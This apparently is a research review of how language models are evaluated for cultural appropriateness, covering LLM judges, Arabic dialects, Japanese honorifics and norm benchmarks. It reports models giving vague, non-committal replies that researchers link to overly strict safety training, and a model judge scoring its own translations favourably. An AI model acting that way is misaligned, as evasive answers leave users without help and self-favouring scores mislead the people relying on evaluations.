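3. If any sentence has an ending that belongs to another level and not to the assigned one, the reply fails.
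4. Otherwise, the judge decides as before.

The program can reject a reply but not approve one, because the lists overlap. For example, *gamnida* and the blunt *ganda* both end in *da*, so the judge still has to tell them apart.

The table shows exact agreement with people, averaged over eight candidate judges. The second column shows the score a judge would get by accepting every reply.

| Level | Accepting everything | Judge alone | Judge with the check |
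| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Hae* (101 replies) | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| *Haeyo* (96 replies) | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| *Hapsyo* (54 replies) | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The starting score of 0.69 makes the judges look more reliable than they were. On *hapsyo*, three of the eight judges scored 0.39 without the check, the same as if they had accepted all 54 replies. With the check, all three scored 1.00. The assistants under test confuse the same two levels, so a judge without the check would have accepted the mistakes they tend to make.

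The gain is large enough to be convincing, but the final figure may be slightly inflated because the researchers noticed the problem while comparing judges with the human labels and then measured the fix on the same labels. The list of endings is also specific to Korean.

A more basic limit is that the check only shows whether a reply uses the level the model was told to use. In a car, the manufacturer has already chosen the level, but choosing it is most of the task in the Japanese apology to a grandmother.

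### When a judge can replace native speakers

A language model judge can replace native speakers if it has agreed with them on the same criterion, in the same community and on the same kind of reply. The replies used to check this agreement should also be similar in quality to those the judge will score later. Researchers should publish the raw agreement, kappa, the mean scores from the judge and the native speakers, and the agreement a judge would get by always giving the most common answer.

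By that standard, judges are ready to check fixed verb forms with a program's help and to separate broken Igbo from fluent Igbo. They could probably rank models on stories like the Luo and Hausa ones, with a new sample of human ratings whenever the judge or the models change much. They aren't ready to decide alone whether content about Igbo customs is true, or whether a reply leaves out something that any local would expect. A judge that scores every model too high by the same amount can still rank them correctly. But whether the amount is the same needs to be tested, because on Igbo content the judge overrated GPT-OSS 120B much more than the other models.

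Deciding what a judge should match is harder when communities disagree. In *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), American and mainland Chinese annotators rated 626 pictures of food, clothing and buildings on questions of taste. Agreement was high within each group, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, but the correlation between the groups was −0.12. Convenience-store food, for instance, suggests low quality to many Americans and a fresh, reliable meal to many Chinese people. The same problem applies to dialogue, although the study covered only pictures.

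Six judges, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones, gave ratings that were closer to the Chinese annotators' than to the American annotators', with average differences of 1.03 and 1.37 points. This is partly because the judges rarely gave a 1 or a 2, and the Chinese annotators tended to be more lenient on the pictures that divided the groups most. A judge can therefore end up closer to one culture's ratings just by rarely giving low ones. Telling the judges to answer as an American reduced the lean toward the Chinese ratings but didn't remove it, and showing them five example ratings slightly increased it.

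A bias like this raises the ranking of models that share it. Suppose a judge treats long explanations as a sign of sincerity. It will score a model whose apologies explain everything higher than one that apologises first and keeps the excuses short, even for users whose colleagues would hear the explanation as an excuse. If a developer then trains on those scores, the next model will explain even more.

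Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. In their example, a judge has a correlation of 0.50 with American annotators and 0.10 with Chinese annotators. Averaging the two figures would make the judge look mediocre overall and hide that it judges American taste passably and Chinese taste poorly.

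## How language, dialect and politeness forms change the score

A low score for cultural appropriateness can come from weak language skills or from missing cultural knowledge. For instance, Llama 3.1 used Mandarin words in a Cantonese recipe, but the error may have come from weak Cantonese rather than missing knowledge of the dish.

Parallel data, which put the same content into two languages or dialects, help to separate these causes. Suppose a conversation about an Egyptian wedding exists in both standard Arabic and Egyptian dialect. A model that picks the right reply only in standard Arabic probably has trouble with the dialect, while one that fails in both probably lacks information about the custom. *BLEnD* instead kept the language fixed and changed the culture, by asking about both North and South Korea in Korean.

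### Language skill and access to knowledge

The separation isn't perfectly clean, because a model may recall a custom more easily in the language in which it read about it. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to measure this effect with multiple-choice questions in 13 languages and about 80 models. They compared each model's ability in the local language with its ability in English, first on questions that have nothing to do with culture and then on questions about the local culture:

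knowledge gap = (local − English, cultural questions) − (local − English, neutral questions)

The second bracket estimates how much worse the model handles the local language in general. Subtracting it leaves any extra advantage that language has on cultural questions.

Ability here is on a scale where one unit multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. For Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the least training text, the models' ability was on average 1.22 units lower than in English on neutral questions and 0.27 units lower on cultural ones. If a model has a 75% chance of answering a question correctly in English, those gaps imply a 47% chance in the local language if the question is neutral and 70% if it is cultural. The knowledge gap is the difference between the two gaps, 0.95 here, and it is positive when models do better in the local language, relative to English, on cultural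 questions than on neutral ones. It was positive in 98% of cases across all the languages and models in the main results.

The direction of translation may explain part of this. Translators had put the neutral questions into the local languages from English, while a model had translated the cultural questions from the local languages into English. If translation makes a question harder, it lowers local-language scores on neutral questions and English scores on cultural ones, and both effects increase the knowledge gap. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, found that all models scored substantially lower when machine translations replaced human ones.

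*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) avoids this imbalance. All its questions come from local sources in 91 languages, and GPT-5.5 translated them all into English. Some questions cover subjects that are the same everywhere, such as mathematics, while others depend on knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices. The last column below shows the result of applying Zhang and colleagues' subtraction to the published accuracies.

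| Model | Neutral questions: original / English | Local knowledge: original / English | Extra advantage of the original language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% / 75.5% | 75.2% / 63.3% | 6.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% / 76.0% | 72.5% / 63.4% | 6.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% / 76.0% | 67.0% / 60.8% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9% / 72.1% | 57.0% / 51.0% | 7.2 points |
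| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7% / 66.8% | 45.3% / 45.6% | 9.8 points |

The extra advantage is positive for all 23 models with published scores, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If a folk practice has no good English name, translation damages a question about it more than a question about algebra. For weaker models, guessing also pulls both local-knowledge scores towards 25%, which shrinks the difference between them.

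On 13.6% of the questions about particular regions, the models as a group did no better than chance in either language, so the language of the question does not explain these failures. The share was over 30% in a few countries, and among countries with many questions it was highest in Ghana and Nigeria. Improving a model's Hausa or Twi would not help it answer a question if it wasn't trained on the relevant fact.

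### The same conversation in two kinds of Arabic

Arabic is well suited to parallel data because people across the Arab world write formal texts in Modern Standard Arabic but mostly speak regional dialects, which differ from it in vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. A model trained mainly on newspapers and books could answer questions about a country's customs correctly in Modern Standard Arabic but do poorly when someone describes the same customs in the local dialect.

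*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) presents ArabCulture-Dialogue, a dataset for comparing how models handle standard and dialectal Arabic. It contains 3,471 short conversations in standard Arabic, and the same conversations in the dialects of 13 countries. They average about six turns and cover 12 everyday topics, such as food, weddings and death. Each ends with three candidate replies, only one of which fits the culture.

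The researchers started from an existing set of questions about Arab customs and worked in five steps:

1. An OpenAI model drafted each conversation in standard Arabic. The paper names GPT-4o in the text but GPT-5 in a diagram.
2. Two native speakers per country, 26 in all, divided the drafts between them and corrected the language and the customs. They also removed passages that gave away the answer. The researchers barred them from using language models.
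3. The same people put the conversations into their own dialect, aiming for natural speech over literal translation. A different annotator then checked each one.
4. The first checks showed that the right reply was sometimes longer than the others or began with a typical conversational filler. Annotators therefore rewrote all three replies to match in length, tone and structure.
5. The researchers inspected another 60 conversations per country and found at most one or two minor problems in each set.

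Without the fourth step, a model could score well by picking the longest reply. Another useful test would be to show models the replies without the conversation and see whether they still beat chance.

The table shows how often each model chose the right reply when the prompt did not name the country. Guessing would score 33.3%.

| Model | Type | Standard Arabic | Dialect | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
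| GPT-5 | Proprietary | 94.3% | 94.8% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 94.2% | 93.9% | −0.3 |
| SILMA-9B | Arabic-centred | 78.3% | 71.6% | −6.7 |
| Hala-9B | Arabic-centred | 77.9% | 73.3% | −4.6 |
| Jais-2 8B | Arabic-centred | 74.0% | 71.0% | −3.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | General | 67.1% | 60.9% | −6.2 |
| Jais 7B | Arabic-centred | 55.4% | 49.8% | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 45.6% | 41.2% | −4.4 |
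| ALLaM-7B | Arabic-centred | 41.8% | 39.8% | −2.0 |
| Fanar-1 9B | Arabic-centred | 39.1% | 35.0% | −4.1 |
| Cohere Arabic 7B | Arabic-centred | 35.5% | 34.2% | −1.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | General | 35.4% | 35.4% | 0.0 |

GPT-5 scored half a percentage point higher in dialect, a difference of about 17 conversations. When the prompt named the region and country, it scored higher in standard Arabic (95.3%) than in dialect (94.8%). GPT-5 therefore shows no clear dialect gap on this task, although the test could easily miss a small one because the model gets about 95% right. Both proprietary models now have successors.

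Most of the small models did worse in dialect. The drops are hard to compare directly because a model that already scores close to chance has little room to fall. SILMA's score fell by more points than Llama's, but SILMA lost only about 15% of its lead over guessing, while Llama lost about 36%.

Gemma 2 also scored lower in dialect than in standard Arabic. On 103 conversations about specifically Moroccan customs, its score fell from 72.8% to 48.5% in Moroccan dialect. On 197 conversations about specifically Egyptian customs, it fell from 75.1% to 65.0% in Egyptian dialect. Gemma evidently had information about many of the Moroccan customs, since it could choose the right reply when the same conversation was in standard Arabic.

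SILMA also had trouble with cultural knowledge. In standard Arabic, it was right on 82.9% of conversations about customs shared across countries but only 71.5% of those about customs specific to one country. That gap is wider than the one between its standard Arabic and dialect scores, but it compares different conversations, which may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

Al Kautsar and colleagues conclude that Arabic-centred models outperform general models of similar size. The Arabic-centred models averaged 57.4% in standard Arabic and 53.5% in dialect, compared with 49.4% and 45.8% for the general models. But individual models varied widely, and Gemma 2 beat four of the seven Arabic-centred models. Some low scores also depended heavily on the prompt. Fanar's score in standard Arabic, for example, rose from 39.1% to 61.8% when the prompt named the region and country.

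### Writing in dialect

Recognising a suitable reply in dialect is easier than writing one. In a second task, the models translated the conversations from standard Arabic into each dialect and back. GPT-5 scored every translation from 1 to 5, including its own and the human annotators'.

| Translator | Right reply chosen in dialect | Translation into dialect | Translation into standard Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
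| GPT-5 | 94.8% | 4.53 | 4.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9% | 4.19 | 4.65 |
| ALLaM-7B | 39.8% | 3.41 | 4.08 |
| Jais 7B | 49.8% | 2.44 | 2.30 |
| Hala-9B | 73.3% | 1.76 | 3.42 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.9% | 1.50 | 3.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.2% | 1.34 | 2.47 |
| SILMA-9B | 71.6% | 1.30 | 2.51 |
| Human annotators | not tested | 3.86 | 4.18 |

The small models rank very differently when they write dialect than when they choose replies. SILMA, among the best at choosing replies, was the worst at writing dialect, while ALLaM, which had barely beaten chance in multiple choice, was the best small translator. Hala's attempts at dialect were mostly standard Arabic, averaging 0.06 on an automatic measure of how dialectal a text is, compared with 0.61 for the human versions. SILMA's multiple-choice score would therefore probably be a poor reason to choose it for an Emirati chatbot.

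Jais 7B often seems to have returned its input almost unchanged. Its output averaged 0.11 on the same measure when prompted for dialect and 0.51 when prompted for standard Arabic, the reverse of what it should have been. Copying preserves the meaning, so GPT-5 still gave these outputs more than 4 out of 5 for meaning.

GPT-5's lead over Gemini is somewhat suspect because GPT-5 was the judge. On BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with the human version, the two were almost tied when translating into dialect, at 0.276 and 0.273. GPT-5 also rated its own translations and Gemini's above those by native speakers. The models may have been better, but the judge may also prefer text like its own. When people checked samples from four dialects, they mostly agreed with GPT-5's ratings of its own translations but much less with its ratings of Qwen's. These checks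 covered meaning and fluency but not whether the dialect was right.

In the third task, models wrote the next turn of a conversation in either standard Arabic or a given dialect. One Moroccan conversation is about preparing for Ramadan. GPT-5 continued it in Moroccan Arabic with a line about getting up early to make pastries and dividing the day between cooking and worship. Gemma 2 wrote that tonight's goal was to make ghee.

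GPT-5, again the judge, rated its own replies and Gemini's slightly higher in dialect than in standard Arabic, while every small model did worse in dialect. By contrast, an automatic language identifier recognised the requested variety in 71.8% of GPT-5's standard replies but only 45.4% of its dialect ones. The dialect figure includes zeros for Libya, Sudan, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen, partly because the identifier's labels don't match national borders. For example, it often labelled convincing Emirati replies as a neighbouring Saudi variety. GPT-5 averaged about 66% in the other nine countries.

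Al Kautsar and colleagues report in their abstract that models did worse in dialect on all three tasks. This is true of nearly all the small models. GPT-5 did worse in dialect on translation and on the language identifier, but not on choosing replies or on the judged quality of new replies. The translation gap may be exaggerated, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling and a good translation can differ from the human one in almost every word.

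The comparison between proprietary and open-weight models is also limited. All the open-weight models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results don't show how a large open-weight model would do. The OpenAI drafts could have favoured GPT-5, but Gemini's nearly identical multiple-choice score suggests that they didn't help GPT-5 much on those questions. A bigger concern is that the annotators translated the dialect versions from standard Arabic and some still show traces of its style, so spontaneous dialect may be harder for models than this test suggests.

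### How Japanese grammar expresses politeness

Evaluators can express the same message in two Arabic dialects and compare the scores. Japanese politeness is harder to separate from culture, because choosing the right verb requires knowing how the people involved relate to each other.

*Keigo*, the Japanese honorific system, has three main kinds of form. Polite forms show courtesy to the listener, respectful forms raise the person who does the action, and humble forms lower the speaker or the speaker's group. "To say" is *iimasu* in the polite form, *ossharu* in the respectful form and *mōsu* in the humble form. Speakers often combine them, as in *osshaimashita* ("said"), which is respectful towards the person who spoke and polite to the listener.

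The right form also depends on who counts as part of the speaker's group. An employee telling a colleague what their department head said might use *Satō-buchō ga osshaimashita*, with the title after the name and a respectful verb. When telling a client the same thing, the employee would normally switch to *buchō no Satō ga mōshimashita*. The boss now counts as part of the employee's side, so the verb is humble and no honorific title follows the name. A model that always uses respectful verbs for bosses will get the second sentence wrong.

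The same boundary affects ordinary verbs. *Ageru* and *kureru* both mean "to give", but *kureru* is for giving to the speaker or someone close to them. If Tanaka gave the speaker's little sister a book, the natural verb is *kureta*, and *ageta* would make the sister sound like an outsider. Since Japanese speakers often leave out subjects and objects, the verb may be the only sign of who gave and who received. *Hon o kureta* is literally "gave book", but a listener will usually understand that someone gave the speaker a book.

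In Japanese, a polite refusal can leave the "no" unsaid. Someone invited for drinks tomorrow may answer *ashita wa chotto…* ("tomorrow is a little…") and stop there, which is a complete refusal. A model that responds by suggesting a later time tomorrow has understood the words but mistaken the refusal for hesitation.

Translation from English is especially difficult because the source text rarely shows how polite the translation should be. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between English and Japanese, explains that English has no grammatical honorifics and that systems translating into Japanese often produce something too casual or use *keigo* (honorific language) wrongly. Korean verb endings cause similar problems, even for the judges that Jeong and colleagues tested.

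### Testing politeness choices one at a time

Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, tried to test these choices separately from fluency. The test, J-PragEval, has 56 items for each of four features: honorifics, dropped subjects, in-group and out-group reference, and indirect refusal. Each item has two possible continuations and two scenarios meant to differ only in the feature being tested, such as whether the listener is a client or a friend. Braun measured which continuation the model gave a higher probability in each scenario, adjusting for length.

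The only model tested was TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model. Its preference switched with the scenario on 93% of the honorific items, 77% of the dropped-subject items, 79% of the in-group items and 43% of the refusals.

However, a model that was polite to friends and casual to clients would also switch every time, so switching doesn't show that the model chooses the right honorifics. Braun also reports accuracy for honorifics, but it was only 55% in one scenario and 34% in the other, which doesn't fit the 93% switch rate. If each scenario has its own right continuation, an item on which the model switches is either right in both scenarios or wrong in both. The number of correct items could then differ between scenarios by at most four, the number of items without a switch. The published accuracies correspond to 31 and 19 correct items, a difference of 12. Until someone resolves this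 discrepancy, the safest reading is only that the model reacts to the social situation.

Braun also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. The classifier distinguished the two scenarios with 96% accuracy for honorifics and 95% for refusals, even though the model's preferences on refusals followed the scenario less than half the time. Braun attributes this to flaws in the refusal items, whose scenarios also differed in other ways and whose indirect answers were longer than the direct ones. Braun wrote all the items, and native speakers have yet to annotate them independently.

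### English emails for a Japanese manager

A study from 2025 tested what a model does with politeness in a practical task. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5, since succeeded, translate five emails from an American employee to a supervisor. The emails ask for a deadline extension, decline an evening event, disagree with a timeline, apologise for sending wrong data and thank the supervisor for approving a proposal. The researchers used three prompts:

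- The plain prompt only asked for a translation into Japanese.
- The audience prompt told the model to act as an experienced translator, explained that a subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a polite, respectful tone.
- The instructional prompt added rules of Japanese business etiquette, such as using surnames with job titles and avoiding direct refusals.

With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the American first names and added *-san* or *-sama*, a little like writing "Dear Mr Bob". It switched to surnames with the audience prompt and began using job titles with the instructional one. The published email asking for an extension has only a placeholder for the supervisor's first name, so the model could replace it with a surname placeholder. A real email that begins "Dear Kenji" may not contain the surname, in which case the user would have to supply it.

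Even without special instructions, the plain translation also dropped the "I" framing from all 19 phrases that used it in the English emails, as Japanese usually does. Phrases that thank the supervisor in advance for agreeing, which can seem presumptuous in Japanese, fell from four in English to two with the plain prompt and none with the others. The instructional prompt also produced more self-criticism, such as blaming the need for an extension on "my failure to check properly". Directness hardly changed with any prompt, although it is one of the best-known differences between American and Japanese business writing. With only five emails, many of these counts are too small to show a trend.

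Fifty native speakers then rated how appropriate the translations were on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 5.52 for the plain prompt, 5.72 for the audience prompt and 5.83 for the instructional prompt. Both detailed prompts scored significantly higher than the plain one, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The gains were also modest, since readers already found the plain translations fairly appropriate, even with first names.

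Tenzer and colleagues conclude that users can get noticeably better translations by adding one line about the recipient. They may well be right, but the audience prompt also included an expert role and an instruction to be polite, so the study doesn't show which part helped. Because the prompt never mentioned surnames, the study does show that GPT-4.5 could apply some conventions without being told about them, even though it didn't apply them when asked only to translate.

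## How model size affects knowing and applying norms

GPT-4.5 used the Japanese manager's surname only when the prompt described the recipient, so it had information that it didn't use by default. A larger model could do better than a small one because it has learned more norms or because it makes better use of the ones it has learned.

Human raters rated large proprietary models higher than small ones, but their ratings can't separate these explanations because the models also differed in training text and tuning. Comparing models of different sizes from one developer's family is more informative because they are built with broadly similar data and methods. This holds most other factors constant, although the developer may tune each size differently or train the small models partly on a larger one's output.

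### Three norms in every question

*CultureForest* (June 2026) is a benchmark of 5,378 scenarios about greetings, business, religion and other everyday matters in 53 countries or regions. Each scenario depends on three norms from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs.

In one scenario, a young Afghan man who has been studying abroad sees his female cousin across the room at a family reunion in Kabul. The norms are to gesture with the right hand, to avoid touching someone of the opposite sex in front of people one doesn't know well, and never to wink at them. GPT-4.1 wrote four ways he might greet her. Three of them break one norm each (a left-handed handshake, a hand on her shoulder, a wink), and the fourth, a hand over his heart and a smile, breaks none. Human reviewers found that the benchmark's options matched the intended pattern 97.7% of the time.

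Each scenario comes in three levels:

- **Easy:** The model picks the best of the four behaviours. Guessing would score 25%.
- **Medium:** The model sees one behaviour at a time and says whether it is appropriate. It scores only if it judges all four correctly, which coin flips would achieve 6.25% of the time.
- **Hard:** The model gets no options and writes its own advice. A small model trained for the purpose, the verifier, then decides whether the reply satisfies each norm, violates it or is neutral.

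On the Hard level of *CultureForest*, a reply earns 1 point for satisfying a norm, loses half a point for being neutral, and loses 1 point for violating the norm. Norms that people may sometimes break count half as much as strict ones. The researchers rescale the result to between −100 and 100. Even the Hard level tests a single reply to a single question, so *CultureForest* doesn't measure how a model handles dialogue.

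The table compares a small and a large model from each of three families.

| Family | Size | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5, with reasoning | 0.8B | 58.6% | 7.3% | 18.1 |
| Qwen3.5, with reasoning | 27B | 94.6% | 50.8% | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 85.6% | 16.4% | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 93.0% | 27.7% | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 80.8% | 27.3% | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | 96.0% | 31.4% | 34.3 |

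The larger model scores higher in every comparison, but the margin varies widely. Llama 70B scores 15 percentage points higher than Llama 8B on Easy but only 4 points higher on Medium. The 70B model is also a later release, so these gains aren't due to size alone. With Qwen2.5, a similar increase in size adds 7 points on Easy and 11 on Medium.

All the top models in the study scored above 90% on Easy, but none scored above 54% on Medium. Some of this drop comes from stricter scoring, as with the harder version of *CulturalBench*. The rest is probably because the models can no longer compare the options directly. The wink is harder to reject when it appears alone, in a paragraph that gives the young man sensible reasons for it, than when a hand over the heart is among the options.

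### Separating knowledge from its use

*CultureForest* splits a model's chance of success into what it knows and what it does with that knowledge. With three norms per question, a model can know none, one, two or all three of them:

P(success) = Σ P(knows k norms) × P(success when it knows k norms), for k = 0, 1, 2, 3

The numbers below are invented for a small and a large model.

| Norms known | Small: how often | Small: success | Large: how often | Large: success |
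| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 8% | 2% | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 8% | 13% | 38% |
| 2 | 40% | 9% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 45% | 60% |

For the small model, the sum is 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.30 × 0.08 + 0.40 × 0.09 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.088, or 8.8%. For the large model, it is 52.5%.

By the same formula, the small model would score 9.3% if it had the large model's knowledge but kept its own success rates, and 46.4% if it had the large model's success rates but kept its own knowledge. In this example, teaching the small model more norms would barely raise its score.

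To test which norms each model knew, the researchers showed it each norm and an opposite version written by GPT-4.1. They counted a norm as known if the model called the norm true and the opposite false. They then compared Medium accuracy on questions where the model knew at least two of the three norms with accuracy on the other questions.

Knowing the norms made almost no difference for the Qwen3.5 models with 0.8B and 2B parameters. It clearly helped the models with 4B or more, which also knew many more norms. Among the top models, GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy even though it knew the fewest norms by this measure. The researchers conclude that the ability to reason with norms emerges with size, and that the bottleneck for large models is using knowledge rather than acquiring it.

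That is plausible, but the evidence has weaknesses. Qwen3.5 0.8B scored 7.3% on Medium, which is about chance, and a model that is close to guessing can't show much benefit from anything. Mistral 7B (3.5%) and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 mini (0.5%) scored below chance. A model that calls every behaviour appropriate would score zero, so these two may tend to say yes. The researchers checked that badly formatted answers didn't cause the low scores, but that check wouldn't detect a tendency to say yes.

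GPT-5.2's low knowledge score may also understate its knowledge. The test requires models to judge whether a statement about a country is generally true, and a model that tends to reject generalisations could answer "false" about a custom it knows.

A third problem is that the questions where a model knows the norms may be easier in other ways, for instance because they are about well-documented countries. The researchers partly addressed this by putting all three norms in the prompt, which raised Medium scores for every model. Within Qwen3.5, the benefit grew with size at first and then levelled off, which does suggest that the smallest models had trouble using norms even when given them.

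### Supplying the norm

A study from November 2026 found the opposite pattern. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, trained a 9B model to write down the norms that apply to a situation, and gave its output to other models before they answered. They used 483 questions, each with a reference norm, and measured coverage, the share of replies that contain at least one claim matching that norm. These are the results for Qwen3.5, calculated from the published scores and gains:

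| Size of the answering model | Coverage without supplied norms | Coverage with supplied norms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8B | 29.2% | 65.6% |
| 4B | 52.4% | 76.8% |
| 27B | 65.4% | 78.9% |

Here the smallest model benefited most. The gap between the 0.8B and 27B models shrank from 36.2 points to 13.3, and the 0.8B model with help matched the 27B model without it. The help came from a 9B model, so this method doesn't get good answers from a 0.8B model alone. The pattern was less regular in Google's Gemma 3 family, where the gain rose from 24.6 points at 1B to 28.0 at 4B, then fell to 17.6 at 27B.

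The two studies probably disagree because they test different abilities. A model can raise its coverage by repeating a norm it has just been given. To do well on the Medium level of *CultureForest*, it has to detect that a polite, well-motivated greeting involves the wrong hand. For the apology to a Japanese grandmother, a small model could probably repeat the advice "speak warmly and plainly" if someone supplied it. It may be less able to detect that its own draft is too stiff, which coverage doesn't test.

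### Replies that don't commit

On the Hard level of *CultureForest*, models almost never recommended breaking a norm. The violation rate was 1.5% or less for every model with published rates. The differences in score come almost entirely from neutral replies.

When violations are close to zero, the Hard score is roughly 100 minus 1.5 times the percentage of neutral verdicts. A model that is neutral half the time and otherwise right scores 25, even though it gives no bad advice. The five small models were neutral about 40% to 56% of the time. Five of the six top models were neutral about 26% to 37% of the time, and the sixth, Llama 4 Scout, was neutral about 40% to 47% of the time. Every model was neutral more often on strict norms than on flexible ones.

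When a small model scores low, its users are more likely to get generic replies than insulting ones. Asked how to apologise to a grandmother, for example, it might reply "be sincere and speak from the heart", which would fit a grandmother anywhere. The researchers describe this as a conservative tendency and suggest that overly strict safety training may contribute to it.

But a model can also get a neutral verdict when it does answer the question. The question in the Hard version of the Afghan scenario is how the young man should greet his cousin without words. A reply that suggests a hand over the heart and no touching is good advice, but it might well get a neutral verdict on the norm about winking because it doesn't mention winking, which few people would think to do. A longer reply that lists everything to avoid would do better. If large models write longer replies, part of their lead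 on this level may come from length.

The violation rate is also hard to measure with this verifier. On replies from models it hadn't seen in training, its verdicts matched the human labels 81% to 86% of the time. It matched them more often than GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Plus did as judges on replies from six of the seven models in the check. But because it gets about one verdict in six wrong, it can't reliably distinguish a violation rate of 0.5% from one of 2%.

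A test of taboos found far more violations because it used a different kind of question. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One is giving a green hat to a Chinese man, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. They asked models directly whether the gift was acceptable, and also wrote "trap" questions that take the taboo act for granted. An invented example is "How should I wrap a green hat for my Chinese father-in-law?" A model fails if it just suggests a way to wrap the hat.

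| Qwen3 model, English questions | Direct questions answered correctly | Traps that led to a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, without reasoning | 63.2% | 75.6% |
| 14B, without reasoning | 70.7% | 72.5% |
| 8B, with reasoning | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| 14B, with reasoning | 76.3% | 67.0% |

The larger model did noticeably better on knowledge of the norms but only slightly better at applying them. For Qwen3 8B and GPT-4o mini, He and colleagues also counted how often a model recognised a taboo in the direct question but then violated it. This happened in 49% to 76% of all cases, depending on the model and language. Gemini 2.5 Pro, presumably much larger than the Qwen models, failed 87% of the English traps.

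The very different violation rates in the two tests don't contradict each other. If a user asks an open-ended question for advice and the model misses a norm, its reply is vague and counts as neutral. The same oversight counts as a violation when the user already plans to do something that breaks the norm. Conversations contain both situations, so a test of dialogue should include some users who are about to make a mistake.

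Both tests count following the norm as correct, so they reward a model that applies norms too rigidly. Borah and colleagues, who compared cultural norms with personal preferences, also tested some larger models. These models allowed the personal preference only 26.2% of the time, even when both people in the scenario supported it. The researchers present this result as preliminary because large models were too expensive to test fully. Still, it shows that following norms more often isn't always better for the people involved.

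### Where size helped little

*CultureForest* also reports results that count against increasing model size as a solution. On the Hard level, Mistral 7B scored 34.99 and Llama 3.3 70B, which is ten times larger, scored 34.33, a negligible difference on a 200-point scale. If size were the main factor, Llama should have had a clear lead. However, the two models come from different developers, so differences in training may hide the effect of size. Mistral also had the highest violation rate of the models with published rates, which fits a model that gives definite responses more readily.

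Size didn't even out the differences between countries either. The researchers compared each model's best and worst country or region and report that the gap didn't shrink as models grew, and that on Medium it widened. For Qwen3.5, it went from 17 points at 0.8B to 51 at 27B. Much of that widening was unavoidable, because a model that scores near zero everywhere can't have a large gap. On Hard, however, the published figures show some narrowing, from 101 points to 78 in Qwen3.5 and from 91 to 87 in Qwen2.5, though the gaps are still large. Models also tended to do well and badly in the same places, with correlations between their country rankings of about 0.72 to 0.98 on Hard, so switching to another large model probably wouldn't help users in the lowest-scoring countries.

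Extra reasoning before answering brought only modest gains. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with it on all three levels; its score on Medium, for example, fell from 52.8% to 49.3%. In an earlier comparison, *CultureScope* (2025) similarly found that larger models usually did better because they had absorbed more knowledge, and that reasoning couldn't make up for missing knowledge.

Some errors seem not to depend on model size. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish norms that hold across cultures from norms that belong to one. Qwen3 32B treated 46.4% of the universal norms as specific to a culture, and Qwen3 235B did so with 46.9%. However, the larger model uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each word, fewer than the smaller model uses.

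Even the biggest models lack some knowledge of norms. The ones Eriksson and colleagues tested underestimated how much norms vary between societies, and asking them in the survey's local language helped only modestly.

### Harder questions in 14 languages

A test can also make knowledge and reasoning depend on each other. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, April 2026) contains 2,610 questions in 14 languages about 51 regions. In one example, a model has to read a question in Chinese, work out which festival falls in late August, recall what different flowers mean and recommend some. The answers are short and objective, so the test doesn't measure dialogue, but the questions resemble ones people might ask an assistant.

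The best result in Lin and colleagues' study was 44.48%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Annotators made easy questions harder where they could, and the researchers removed every question that all 15 model set-ups got right, so the figure isn't the share of ordinary cultural questions that Gemini could answer. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier and have successors.

The comparisons within families are more useful:

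| Larger or higher-tier model | Smaller or lower-tier model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 44.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 33.7% | 10.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4, 36.7% | Claude Sonnet 4, 32.8% | 3.9 points |
| Qwen3 235B, 22.5% | Qwen3 30B, 17.6% | 4.9 points |

Only Qwen's sizes are public, so the first two rows compare product tiers rather than known parameter counts. Still, the more capable model was ahead in all three families. The Gemini and Qwen models had web search and the Claude models didn't, yet Qwen3 235B was far behind both Claude models.

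More reasoning effort raised Gemini's score by 5.2 points but made almost no difference to GPT-5, which scored between 37.2% and 37.6% at every setting. Web search added 6.6 points for Gemini and lowered Qwen3 235B's score slightly. A model can evidently have access to the right information and still not benefit from it, as *CultureForest* also found with norms in the prompt.

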